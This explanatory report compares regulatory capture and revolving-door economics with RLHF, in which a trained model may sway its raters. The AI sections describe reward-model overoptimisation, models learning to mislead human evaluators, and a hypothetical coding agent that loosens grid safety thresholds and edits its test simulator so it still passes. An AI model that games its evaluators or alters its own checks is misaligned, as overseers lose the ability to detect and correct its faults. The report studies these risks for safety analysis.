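# Regulatory capture and auditor dependence as models of AI systems that influence their evaluators

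## Correctors, and why what they check may influence them

Many institutions rely on someone whose job is to judge others and make them change. A utility commission decides what an electricity company may charge. An auditor examines a company's accounts before investors rely on them. The developers of AI chatbots pay people to compare a model's answers, then train the model towards the answers those people preferred. Economists have studied regulation and auditing for decades, partly because both can go wrong when the company under inspection influences the inspector. They call it regulatory capture when an industry, by its own action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. A newer question is whether something similar happens between an AI system and the people who train it, and the answer depends on how the training works.

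This report uses the same terms for all three cases. A corrector is a person, body or model whose verdict is supposed to change the behaviour of what it checks. The checked party is the firm or AI system being judged. The principal is the group the check is done for, such as customers, investors or users.

### Proxies and human feedback

Correctors seldom observe the thing the principal cares about. They observe a proxy, which is something easier to measure, such as exam scores in place of learning. Proxies have advantages, as *Against Proxy* notes, and often there is no alternative. The trouble starts when somebody pursues the proxy hard. A school that drills its pupils for the exam can raise scores without teaching them more. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about the problem in 1975. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it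 ceases to be a good measure," came later and is not his. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes the version that matters for chatbots. People have to check a response carefully to find out how helpful or accurate it is, which is slow and expensive, so the company trains a model to predict what people would prefer and optimizes against the prediction.

That prediction model is central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for turning a raw language model into an assistant. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because it is in effect a rule for turning prompts into responses. The policy writes two responses to each of many prompts, and a person, the rater, marks the better one. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to give each response a score, so that the scores predict the raters' choices. Under the usual formula,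 a rater prefers a response with score s to one with score t with probability 1/(1 + e^(t − s)). A response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance.

The next stage trains the policy, which writes new responses for the reward model to score. An algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. Raters take no part in this stage because the reward model does the scoring for them.

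But the reward model has learned only from the old policy's responses, and the new policy's responses are different. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual result, which researchers call overoptimisation. The reward model's score keeps rising, while quality as people would judge it rises for a while and then often falls. To remedy this, developers commonly collect new comparisons on the new policy's responses, retrain the reward model on them, and train the policy again.

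### The argument from continual correction

These repeated rounds are one reason for optimism about flawed training signals. In premises, the argument runs:

1. Any proxy that developers can write down or train will drift from the goal as optimization proceeds.
2. Correctors notice the drift while it is still small.
3. They revise the proxy, and the next round of training follows the revised version.
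4. So the gap between proxy and goal stays small, even though no single proxy is ever right.

The first premise has plenty of support. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that errors of approximation, estimation and optimization guarantee some deviation however well developers specify the objective. The third is plausible too. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) is pessimistic about fixed objectives because nobody can list all the failures in advance, but it grants that a designer can typically patch a reward function against a particular failure once someone has identified it. Laboratories also have plans that rely on correction. A 2025 essay on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog proposes "putting up bumpers", meaning many largely independent ways of catching early signs that a model has the wrong aims, so that its developers can change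 course.

George Dantzig, who in 1947 devised the simplex algorithm for optimizing a quantity under linear constraints, once used it to plan his own meals. He told the story in a 1990 essay, which Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) discusses. According to *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, the first computed diet included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer contained 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he gave up and ate a common-sense diet. The patches never produced a good menu, so the example is mixed evidence for revising proxies. But no harm resulted, because each absurdity was obvious to Dantzig and the list of foods could not influence his judgment.

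*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) states the argument mathematically. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but a robot's objective includes only some of them. Because resources are limited, increasing the included attributes eventually reduces the others. In the paper's example, the designers of a recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only the first two in its objective. Total value rises at first, levels off and then falls. The paper proves that, under fairly general conditions, optimizing any fixed, incomplete objective eventually lowers total value, and the losses can be arbitrarily large.

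The result changes if the person can replace the objective at regular intervals. Each time, the person picks the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource, and the robot works on those until the next revision. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that value then goes up, as long as some attributes still matter more than others. Their proof assumes that the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly compared with the time between revisions, and doesn't hinder the person's ability to adjust the objective. It also assumes that the person sees the true state of the world at every interval, which is easy to miss because it is part of the set-up.

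Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) also provide experimental support in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, where they ran four rounds of the RLHF loop on a small policy. They compared the reward model with a gold reward, a better measure of quality, which came from a much larger model that also stood in for the human raters. In the first round, hard optimization drove the gold reward below zero. When they pooled all the comparison data and restarted the policy from its original state each time, later rounds avoided that collapse, and the reward model moved closer to the gold reward. Gains faded after about three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained. Policies that continued from the previous round's version struggled to recover from early damage.

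I would call this good evidence for the third premise and no evidence about the second.

 The simulated rater was a fixed model, and nothing the policy wrote could change its standards or tire it out.

### What happens if the corrector weakens

The objection to the optimistic argument concerns that second premise. Training pushes the policy towards whatever raises the rater's score, including better work, work whose faults the rater cannot find, and anything that makes the rater more lenient. The training algorithm cannot tell these apart because it receives only the score. Nobody has to intend the result, and it may surprise even the developers.

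Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with real people. They asked 35 freelancers to judge answers to questions about long passages, and 10 students to judge computer programs, produced by models before and after RLHF. On the passages, with a reward model built from a widely used set of public preferences, approval rose by 9.4 percentage points while correctness barely changed, and the raters' error rate rose from 40.8% to 48.2%. On the programs, approval rose by 14.3 points and the error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The passage raters had an incentive to be accurate, since they earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one, but they had only three minutes per question. The models were also small and are well out of date, so the exact figures should not be applied to current systems. The direction of the effect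 still counts against premise two, because the same kind of rater, doing the same job, made more mistakes after the models were trained than before.

A checked party might also alter the tools used to check it. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing regular simulation tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, which reduces the number of outages, and edits the simulator so that its code still passes. This is only a thought experiment, but it shows why "correctors will notice" is a claim that needs support, since the agent can change the simulator that correctors would rely on to notice.

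A toy model, with no data behind it, illustrates how much the gap between proxy and goal depends on the corrector. Suppose that in each round the corrector removes a fraction c of the gap, and optimization then adds an amount g. A gap of G at the end of one round becomes (1 − c)G + g at the end of the next. The gap stops changing when the amount removed, cG, equals the amount added, g, so it settles at g/c.

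At c = 0.5 the gap settles at 2g. At c = 0.1 it eventually settles at 10g, but if it starts at zero, it is only about 6.5g after ten rounds. At c = 0 it grows by g every round without limit. The optimistic argument therefore depends on c not falling, and c falls if either the raters become more lenient or the faults become harder to see.

Once the gap in this model has settled, the corrector removes exactly g per round, whatever c is. A weak corrector facing a gap of 10g fixes as much each round as a strong one facing 2g. A steady record of problems found and fixed is therefore no evidence that the corrector is strong. To find out whether it is, someone has to measure the gap separately. Wen and colleagues could do this because their questions came with answers from readers who had no time limit.

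None of this means that c must fall. *Success without dignity* says the danger depends on how much an AI system can improve its score by deceiving or manipulating its supervisors, but adds that laboratories have several reasons besides fear of catastrophe to invest in accurate feedback. AI can also help the correctors. In the comments on Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay on how humanity might lose control through easily measured goals, Carl Shulman argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and undo much of the earlier manipulation. In reply to a related point, Christiano said that most ways of corrupting an AI system's sensors pass through stages that a weaker AI could recognise. He expected this defence to fail eventually, but late.

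The toy model also rests on two optimistic assumptions, that g stays constant and that there is always another round. A more capable policy may open a larger gap each time. Marklund and colleagues prove, for a stylised setting, that a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes tends towards catastrophe. A corrector who notices that kind of failure afterwards may have no chance to revise anything.

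### Who plays which role

The comparison with regulators and auditors is useful only if the roles correspond, including who chooses and pays the corrector. The table shows a typical arrangement, though details vary by country and developer.

| | Utility regulation | Company audit | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked party | The utility | The company and its managers | The policy |
| Corrector | The commission | The audit firm | Raters, and the reward model built from their choices |
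| Principal | Customers and the public | Investors | Users and the public |
| Who chooses the corrector | Elected officials or voters | The company's board, often with a shareholder vote | The developer |
| Who pays the corrector | The public, often through a levy on utilities | The company | The developer |

The most obvious hazard is in the audit column, where the company being audited pays the auditor. In RLHF, the policy doesn't hire or pay the raters, and in ordinary training it reaches them only through the responses they read. The developer does the hiring, just as Wen and colleagues recruited and paid the raters in their study, but the developer is hardly disinterested because it also sells the model.

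Two levels of influence are easily confused here. A model may influence its raters through responses that training has selected for winning approval. An AI company may influence the people who evaluate the company, such as outside testers and government agencies, through the usual means of a large firm, including contracts, job offers, and control over access and information. Regulatory capture in the familiar sense applies directly to the company, but applying it to the model is an analogy that needs its own evidence. Wen and colleagues' results concern a model and its raters, so they are not evidence about whether AI companies sway their evaluators. Similarly, a company's regulator could be fully independent even if the company's raters regularly approve wrong answers.

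*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) lists regulatory capture among the risks of reinforcement learning, the family of methods to which RLHF belongs. Its concern is with deployed systems and real agencies. For example, a designer of self-driving cars decides which signals the cars will take in, and might leave out costly ones such as the movements of pedestrians. If those cars come to dominate the roads, their sensors become the main interface for traffic, and the agencies responsible for the roads may end up redesigning streets to suit the cars. The paper compares this with the closeness between American aviation and communications regulators and the industries they oversee. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies the comparison to training itself, with the policy as the firm and the reward model as its regulator.

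## What counts as regulatory capture

Comparing a reward model to a captured regulator is only informative if captured regulators differ from ones that are lenient, mistaken, or right to agree with the industry. Economists and political scientists have argued for more than fifty years about how to tell them apart. Their definitions differ mostly in how much someone has to prove to show that a regulator is captured.

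### Stigler's market for regulation

For much of the twentieth century, most economists assumed that governments regulate industries to protect the public, for example from monopoly prices. Stigler (1971), in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation for themselves and are its main beneficiaries. Political scientists had already described agencies that were cosy with the industries they regulated. According to Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, Stigler added an economic explanation for this. Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture".

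Stigler treats regulation as a product with buyers and sellers. Industries want it because the state can compel people, which no company can do. The state can pay subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products (as butter producers wanted for margarine) and enforce fixed prices. Stigler expected most industries to prefer barriers to entry over cash subsidies, because any newcomer could claim a share of the cash. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal agency that licensed airlines, which had not let in any new major carriers since its creation in 1938.

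Politicians supply regulation because they need votes and money, and industries can offer both. The public could outvote any industry, but each voter has little reason to pay attention. Suppose a rule costs each of 10 million customers $5 a year and gives ten companies $4 million each. The customers lose $50 million and the companies gain $40 million, so the country is worse off. But no customer would sensibly spend more than $5 fighting the rule, or even finding out about it, while each company could spend millions defending it.

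Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railways. He expected higher limits where farmers owned many trucks, where the roads were good, and where railways carried freight over long distances, since trucks competed mainly on short trips. For four-wheel trucks, these three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states, and the limit was about 2,900 pounds higher for each extra 100 miles in the average rail haul. For six-wheel trucks, they accounted for only about a quarter, and the estimated effect of road quality was not statistically significant, although Stigler described all three factors as significant. His most direct evidence was that Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station but only 7,000 if it served two or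 more, and so competed with the railway.

Stigler's other test concerned occupational licences, which keep out competitors by making unlicensed practice a crime. He asked whether states licensed an occupation earlier if it had more members, or if more of them worked in large cities, where organising is easier. He estimated 22 effects across 11 occupations. Nine were statistically significant, all in the direction he expected. The other 13 were not significant, and were often in the opposite direction. Stigler called the results "not robust" and partly blamed crude data. He claimed only "a modicum" of additional support from a further comparison of licensed and unlicensed occupations.

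A bigger problem, which Stigler didn't acknowledge, is that his correlations also fit the theory he wanted to replace, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out. Long rail hauls may be typical of thinly populated states, where heavy trucks endanger fewer people. States may have licensed occupations first where customers most needed protection from bad practitioners. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, judged the economists' version of capture the most promising available, but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the evidence.

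### Peltzman's correction

The economist Sam Peltzman put Stigler's theory into mathematical form in 1976 and changed its main prediction. In his model, the regulator faces demands from consumers as well as the industry and looks for the outcome that wins the most political support, so the industry rarely gets everything it wants.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a monopoly makes each unit for $10 and sells 50 − p units at a price of p dollars. Its profit is (p − 10)(50 − p), which peaks at $400 when the price is $30. At $29 the profit is $399, so a regulator who orders that one-dollar cut costs the company $1 and saves its customers slightly more than $20. Even a regulator who counts a dollar of profit as heavily as five dollars of customers' money would set the price at about $27.80. The last bit of monopoly profit costs customers far more than it earns the company, so a politician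 who needs any consumer support has reason to set the price below the monopoly level.

Stigler had noticed a similar compromise. When the government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%, because small firms also have votes. But Peltzman's version of the theory made compromise normal. Even an influential industry would then lose some fights, so occasional defeats are weak evidence against capture.

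### What an agency can hide

Carrigan and Coglianese also criticise Stigler for making little effort to distinguish legislators from the officials who work for them. The difference matters because legislatures rely on agencies for information, and an agency that knows something the legislature doesn't has something to bargain with. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1988) model this relationship with three levels: Congress as the principal, an agency that reports to it, and a firm that the agency supervises.

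The firm is either efficient or inefficient, and only the firm knows which for certain. The agency investigates and either finds proof or learns nothing. It can't forge proof, but it can hide proof by claiming that it found none. Congress sees only the agency's report and the firm's final costs.

Suppose a project would cost an inefficient firm $100 million and an efficient one $90 million with no effort to cut costs. Managers can cut costs, but each further cut is harder. Cutting $x million takes effort worth $x²/40 million. Congress would like an inefficient firm to cut $20 million and deliver the project for $80 million. This cut takes effort worth $10 million, so Congress pays the firm $10 million on top of its costs.

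An efficient firm could pretend to be inefficient and take the same contract. It would reach $80 million by cutting only $10 million, with effort worth $2.5 million, and keep the other $7.5 million as profit. Economists call this profit an information rent, because the firm earns it only by knowing something Congress doesn't. Congress can do better by offering a separate contract for delivering at $70 million, but an efficient firm will choose it only if the profit is at least $7.5 million. If the agency proves the firm is efficient, Congress can demand the lower cost and pay only for the effort, which eliminates the rent.

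So the firm would pay up to $7.5 million for the agency's silence. An inefficient firm would pay nothing, because it earns no rent either way. Influence is also wasteful. A bribe carries legal risk, and officials value favours at less than they cost. Suppose it costs the firm $1.50 to give officials something they value at $1. Then the most it can offer is worth $5 million to them, and they'll report honestly if doing so earns them at least that much. In general, with Φ for the firm's rent, R for the agency's reward for reporting, and k for what the firm spends per dollar of benefit to the agency, the condition is:

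kR ≥ Φ, or R ≥ Φ/k.

One remedy is for Congress to pay the agency $5 million for reporting, which is cheaper than letting the firm keep $7.5 million. The other is to shrink the rent by asking less of a firm that Congress believes to be inefficient. If that firm has to cut only $14 million, an efficient firm gains less by imitating it.

| | Demanding contract | Relaxed contract |
|---|---|---|
| Final cost required of a supposedly inefficient firm | $80m | $86m |
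| Payment for its effort | $10m | $4.9m |
| Total bill if it really is inefficient | $90m | $90.9m |
| Rent an efficient firm gains from silence | $7.5m | $4.5m |
| Reward needed for honest reporting | $5m | $3m |

The relaxed contract wastes $0.9 million whenever the firm is inefficient and the agency can't prove it, but it lowers both the rent and the reward. If the two kinds of firm are equally likely and the agency finds proof half the time, the waste averages about $0.2 million per project and the savings average $1.25 million. Laffont and Tirole find more generally that when capture is possible, Congress pays the agency for evidence and also weakens the firm's incentive to cut costs.

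No bribes change hands in this model, because Congress makes honesty more rewarding than taking a bribe. An investigator who looked only for bribes would find none and might conclude that capture was not a problem, even though the threat of it had made the project more expensive. The paper also lists inducements other than cash bribes: personal friendships, campaign contributions to politicians with power over the agency, freedom from public criticism, and jobs after leaving office. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) shows that a firm may prefer offering such jobs to paying bribes.

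The model also complicates Peltzman's view that interest groups' pressures balance. Laffont and Tirole add a group of local residents who suffer from the firm's pollution. They too gain if Congress stays uninformed, because poor information leads to lower output and so less pollution. The residents' pressure then adds to the firm's instead of cancelling it. Consumers who want high output have no power over the agency in this model, because the only favor it can offer is to withhold information from Congress, which raises prices.

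Laffont and Tirole generously assume that Congress serves the public, which they call an oversimplification, and that it knows how much the firm stands to gain from silence. If Congress underestimates that gain, it will set the reward too low.

### A stricter definition

None of this shows how often capture happens. In *Regulatory Capture*, Dal Bó (2006) surveyed the theory using a three-level model like Laffont and Tirole's. He also surveyed the research on outcomes, revolving doors and ways of selecting regulators. He found little evidence on the causes and consequences of capture. Moss and Carpenter wrote in the *Conclusion* to a 2014 book on capture that this was still broadly true.

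Loose definitions made the problem worse. *Regulation and Regulatory Capture*, citing Dal Bó, describes capture as a process in which regulated firms influence and manipulate the authorities that are supposed to supervise them. That definition fits Laffont and Tirole's firm, but it doesn't require showing that the public lost. Stigler went further in a later note and recommended inferring a law's purpose from who benefits. The economist Roger Noll warned that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

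Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, therefore ask for more. For them, a repeated turn towards the industry's interest counts as capture only if it comes about "by the intent and action of the industry itself." It may happen in the writing of a law or in its application. Somebody who alleges capture should:

1. say what the public interest required, clearly enough that a critic could show the claim to be wrong;
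2. show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted;
3. show that the industry acted to bring this about, meant to, and was effective enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the change.

An industry's gain is not enough by itself to show capture, because it could come from coincidence, a mistake, or a rule that serves the public well. Carpenter and Moss admit that by requiring intent they may miss real cases, but they accept this because they think false diagnoses are far more common. Whether intent should be part of the definition is a separate dispute.

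In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book, Wallach rightly calls the definition exceptionally demanding. The editors' best example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, and even there they don't think anyone has fully proved how far the capture went. A standard that almost no case meets protects agencies from careless accusations, but it also means that a failure to prove capture is little evidence that the agency is independent.

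They also distinguish weak from strong capture. Under weak capture, the industry's influence makes regulation worse, but the public is still better off than it would be with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a new agency and policy. In the simplest case, if a regulation has benefits B and costs K, and capture destroys value C, capture is strong when C is greater than B − K.

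Suppose a safety rule brings benefits of $100 million and costs $60 million to run and obey, for a net gain of $40 million. If industry pressure destroys $15 million of that gain, the public is still $25 million better off with the rule, so the sensible response is to repair it. If the pressure destroys $50 million, the public loses $10 million overall. Whether a rule is strongly captured depends on its original net gain as well as the size of the influence. A rule with a net gain of only $5 million becomes strongly captured after a loss of $6 million.

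This distinction shows why evidence of capture doesn't by itself justify deregulation, though Stigler's followers often treated it as if it did. Moss and Carpenter suspect that most agencies suffer from weak capture at worst. This is a reasonable guess rather than a measured rate, because they base it largely on American agencies examined in their own book. They also note that industries now push more often to weaken regulation than to build it up as a barrier against competitors. They call capture that weakens regulation "corrosive", and deregulation would give the industry behind it what it wants.

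### Rules that help everyone

In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies for broadcasting. The decision spared existing stations some competition, and scholars later treated it as a classic case of capture. David Moss and Jonathan Decker reexamined the historical record for the 2014 book and found essentially no evidence of capture. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision, and the manufacturers worried, among other things, that a wider band would make existing sets obsolete. Broadcasters were divided, and Wallach notes that some were the strongest supporters of a wider band, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that incumbents had secured the decision.

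Tobacco regulation is harder to classify. In the 2000s Philip Morris lobbied hard for the Food and Drug Administration to regulate cigarettes, and in 2009 Congress passed a law giving the agency that power. One contributor to the book presents the law as a public health agency's victory over industry, but Wallach finds it easy to believe that the company wanted rules that would keep out upstart competitors.

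Both could be right. The company plainly acted, and it may have had the motive that Wallach suggests. Whether policy moved away from the public interest depends on what the law is compared with. If it was better for the public than no federal regulation but worse than the law Congress would have passed without the lobbying, it is weakly captured. Finding out would require reconstructing what Congress would otherwise have done, which is much harder than listing who gained.

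### Experts who agree with the industry

Agencies in technical fields often depend on companies for information. Nolan McCarty's chapter in the book models this and finds that decisions can favor industry even when officials are trying to serve the public, because they can't learn enough from anyone else. The result may still be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated.

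From the outside, an agency that relies on the industry's expertise looks much like a captured one, but the two differ in what their officials know. In Laffont and Tirole's model the agency has proof and hides it, while McCarty's agency has to learn from the industry because it lacks expertise of its own. Internal records of what staff had found would therefore be better evidence of capture than a long list of decisions in the industry's favor. Wallach similarly criticizes another chapter for inferring capture from the influence of business comments on transport rules, since its data can't show whether the companies controlled the agency or made good arguments.

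James Kwak describes a case in between, which he calls cultural capture. Officials sincerely believe they are serving the public, but they come to see the world as the industry does because they identify with its people, defer to their status, or want to stay on good terms with them. Under a strict reading of Carpenter and Moss's definition, this isn't capture unless the industry cultivated those feelings on purpose. It would still be a serious problem for the public, and Kwak thinks it is widespread.

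Even outright corruption may not be enough to establish capture. The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, had documented cases of bribery and excessive gifts. But Christopher Carrigan found that voters and elected officials broadly supported its emphasis on energy production. The bribes show that companies acted, and presumably what they wanted, but not that the companies caused the policy. If politicians would have demanded the same drilling anyway, Carpenter and Moss's third condition is not met.

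### Deregulation after 1975

Critics have a good historical objection to Stigler. Within a decade or so of his article, the United States had deregulated airlines, trucking, telecommunications and natural gas. If small, organised groups usually beat the public, the rules that protected these industries should have lasted.

Peltzman saw part of this from the inside, as he described in an essay that Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues published in *George Stigler 50 Years Later*. In 1970–71 he worked for President Nixon's economic advisers and sat on a committee that wanted more competition in trucking and rail. Truckers and the Teamsters, their workers' union, lobbied against it, while the shippers and railways that stood to gain did little. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, told the committee that most House members had truckers and a Teamsters branch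 in their districts and that the plan had to die, which it did. In 1975, as president, Ford made the same reform a top priority, and within five years every item on the committee's agenda was law.

Peltzman argues that the old system had become too expensive. Inflation made falling freight prices politically attractive, and the government had taken over a bankrupt railway whose losses ran to several billion dollars. In 1985, according to Wallach's summary, Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk argued instead that the theory of capture had itself changed how officials of both parties talked about regulation. Heads of the criticised commissions accepted the criticism and began the reforms themselves, and the industries put up surprisingly little resistance.

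Either way, Stigler's "as a rule" was too strong. Peltzman's model of a regulator who balances competing groups explains repeal better, because a change in the costs to other groups can change the best political bargain. But part of this advantage comes from the model's flexibility. Unless somebody measures each group's political strength separately, it can explain a rule's survival and its repeal equally well. Peltzman thinks that capture theory is most useful for explaining what happens once an agency exists, and that economists still have no good theory of why regulation begins or ends.

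Carpenter and Moss's definition avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require capture to be permanent. The trucking story meets much of their test. Truckers lobbied for rules that kept freight prices high, a politician said he stopped reform because of their lobbying, and prices fell once the rules were gone. But the evidence of influence is one participant's recollection, and it concerns pressure on Congress and the White House rather than on the commission that regulated the truckers.

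## How regulators come to depend on the firms they regulate

The truckers put pressure on elected politicians. An agency's staff can be influenced in other ways, because they deal with the companies regularly and often need something from them. A company can offer officials gifts or a future job. It usually knows things that the agency doesn't, and it may do part of the agency's work. Officials may also share the outlook of the people they inspect. These kinds of influence leave different evidence, and a rule that blocks one may not stop the others.

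### Money and gifts

Gifts are the easiest channel to document, but what the giver got in return is much harder to show. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General, in *Island Operating Company, et. al* (2010), investigated the Minerals Management Service's office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, whose inspectors checked offshore oil platforms and cited companies for violations. Federal rules barred them from accepting gifts worth more than $20 at a time or $50 a year. But companies paid for their lunches and their places in shooting, fishing and golf tournaments. One inspector admitted to attending 12 such events. Two others flew to a college football game in Atlanta on a private plane with an offshore company's manager. From 2005 to 2009, only one employee in the Gulf region declared any gifts.

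One inspector told investigators that the companies got a "better working relationship" and that he had never overlooked a violation. Another wrote in a 2006 e-mail that he accepted gifts from "good friends that I wouldn't write up anyway." That comes close to admitting leniency, but if he meant it, he was lenient because of the friendship, and the gifts made little difference.

The case of Don Howard, a regional supervisor in New Orleans, looks more like an exchange. Between 2004 and 2006 he accepted trips and other gifts worth about $6,678 from a drilling contractor. He then improperly issued a letter, apparently at the contractor's request, directing the contractor to salvage a sunken rig. The letter seemed important to the contractor's attempt to collect $90 million in insurance. But Howard pleaded guilty only to making a false statement, for failing to report gifts, so no court established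 that he issued the letter in return for them.

The agency dismissed Howard in January 2007, and gift-taking at Lake Charles then fell sharply. Ordinary enforcement can evidently reduce influence through gifts. It has less misconduct to act on when the reward is a salary the official will earn openly after leaving, or when the party being checked legitimately pays the checker, as companies pay their auditors.

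### The prospect of a job

People call movement between agencies and industry the revolving door. The Inspector General's staff also reviewed inspections in the agency's New Orleans district, and found that one inspector had made 47 visits to platforms run by Island Operating Company and recorded 16 violations. In June 2008 he began discussing a job with the company. He inspected its platforms four more times, found no violations, and left to work there in August. This was a clear conflict of interest, but four inspections are too few to show that he was lenient. Even if each of the 16 violations came from a different visit, 31 of the 47 earlier visits were clean. At that rate, four clean visits in a row would happen by chance about 19% of the time.

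The prospect of a job with a regulated company can influence an official long before anyone discusses it. De Chiara and Schwarz model a company that needs approval for a series of products and an agency that employs a new examiner for each one. The examiner may find proof that a product is dangerous, and can sometimes hide that proof. After he reports, the company may offer him a job.

If a company needed only one approval, the examiner would have no reason to expect a generous salary in return for leniency. Once it had the approval, the company would offer him only what he could earn elsewhere. But when the process repeats, later examiners can see how the company treated earlier ones, and they stop being lenient if it ever fails to reward a lenient examiner. So the company pays lenient examiners well to keep later ones lenient.

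Suppose that each approval is worth $10 million to the company, that one product in five is dangerous, and that examiners can always hide the proof. Leniency is then worth an average of $2 million per product. Suppose also that the company values a dollar in the next period at 90 cents today. If it pays every examiner who reports no danger $1.8 million more than he could earn elsewhere, it still gains $200,000 per product. Breaking the pattern would save $1.8 million now but lose $200,000 in every later period, and those losses are also worth $1.8 million today. Any larger premium would tempt the company to stop paying. With G for the value of an approval, q for the share of dangerous products and δ for today's value of a dollar next period, the rule is:

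largest credible premium = δqG.

If the company dealt with the agency less often, so that δ was only 0.5, the limit would fall to $1 million. An examiner will still report honestly if he would rather lose the premium than hide the proof, for example because he fears exposure.

In this model, examiners notice who gets good jobs and come to expect the same treatment. That expectation becomes an industry norm without anyone making an offer or an agreement. A secret bribe can't create such a norm, because later examiners can't see whether the company paid it. Since paying wouldn't improve its reputation, the company would have no reason to pay once the report was in. If it paid in advance, the examiner would have no reason to keep his side of the bargain. Bribery therefore needs an agreement that the two sides can enforce, or examiners who tell each other about their payments.

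Rules against bribery are designed to find secret payments and agreements, and whistleblower protection helps only if someone has an agreement to reveal. A norm of hiring examiners requires neither, and the company can defend each appointment by saying it wanted a skilled employee, which may well be true. De Chiara and Schwarz suggest a conditional ban, under which examiners may join the industry only after reporting evidence against the company. They admit that this works less well where companies can make their own products safer, because a company might invest too little in safety so that it can hire more examiners.

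The economist Yeon-Koo Che argued in 1995 that the prospect of a job in industry can make officials better at their current jobs. In his model, ambitious officials acquire technical expertise if employers want it, and enforce the rules more aggressively as a result, but they cultivate contacts within the agency if employers want those instead. The effect of the revolving door then depends on which of the two employers pay for, and this may vary from one agency to another.

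### Patent examiners and securities lawyers

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found evidence of favouritism at the US patent office. Most inventors apply for patents through law firms, some of which later hire patent examiners. The study matched about a million applications with the examiners who decided them and with the firms that later hired some of those examiners. The office assigns applications roughly at random within each technical unit, so examiners couldn't pick easy cases from firms they liked.

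Patent examiners granted 12.6–17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. The lower figure accounts for how generous each examiner generally was and how often each firm usually succeeded. The patents that examiners granted to their future employers also received 21–27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that examiners approved weaker applications from these firms.

Examiners who later joined a firm were also about five percentage points more generous to other firms in the same postal area, even though those firms never hired them. They also favoured firms near the colleges they had attended, where they were likely to look for work. The favouritism was weaker in years when firms were hiring few examiners. These patterns suggest that examiners were favouring potential employers, and not just applying for jobs at firms whose applications had impressed them.

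Nostalgia could explain that last result. Chicago Booth describes research in which credit analysts rated bonds from their home states more leniently if they had moved away than if they still lived there. However, patent examiners who stayed at the agency did not favour firms near their old colleges, and nostalgia should have affected them too.

Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that explicit deals, tacit understandings and social norms would all produce the same pattern. Their results therefore fit De Chiara and Schwarz's theory without confirming its mechanism. Because the examiners who later left for private practice handled only 7% of applications, this favouritism probably had a much smaller effect on the patent system as a whole.

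*Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) found support for Che instead. The paper followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. The lawyers had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007, and about 31% of them later joined private law firms. It measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the case also led to criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

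Where a case involved damages, lawyers who later joined law firms won larger amounts than their colleagues, but they were no more likely to bring about criminal proceedings or charges against the chief executive. Lawyers who joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC were tougher on all three measures. Firms at the 75th percentile of this specialisation hired lawyers whose cases had brought 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive than those hired by firms at the median. Che's theory would suggest that such specialised firms value knowledge of SEC enforcement most. But on some measures, lawyers bound for these firms were more lenient if they worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or if their new firm employed many former SEC staff, perhaps because contacts mattered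 more in those settings.

The study's main weakness is that it includes only cases in which the SEC filed charges. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer might have avoided bringing a case at all, and the SEC doesn't release data on investigations that ended without charges. Michael Smallberg, of the Project on Government Oversight, raised a similar concern in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, noting that his group had found contacts between current and former staff long before litigation. The study found no sign of greater leniency in cases with heavy press coverage, which staff would have found hard to drop, but this addresses the concern only indirectly.

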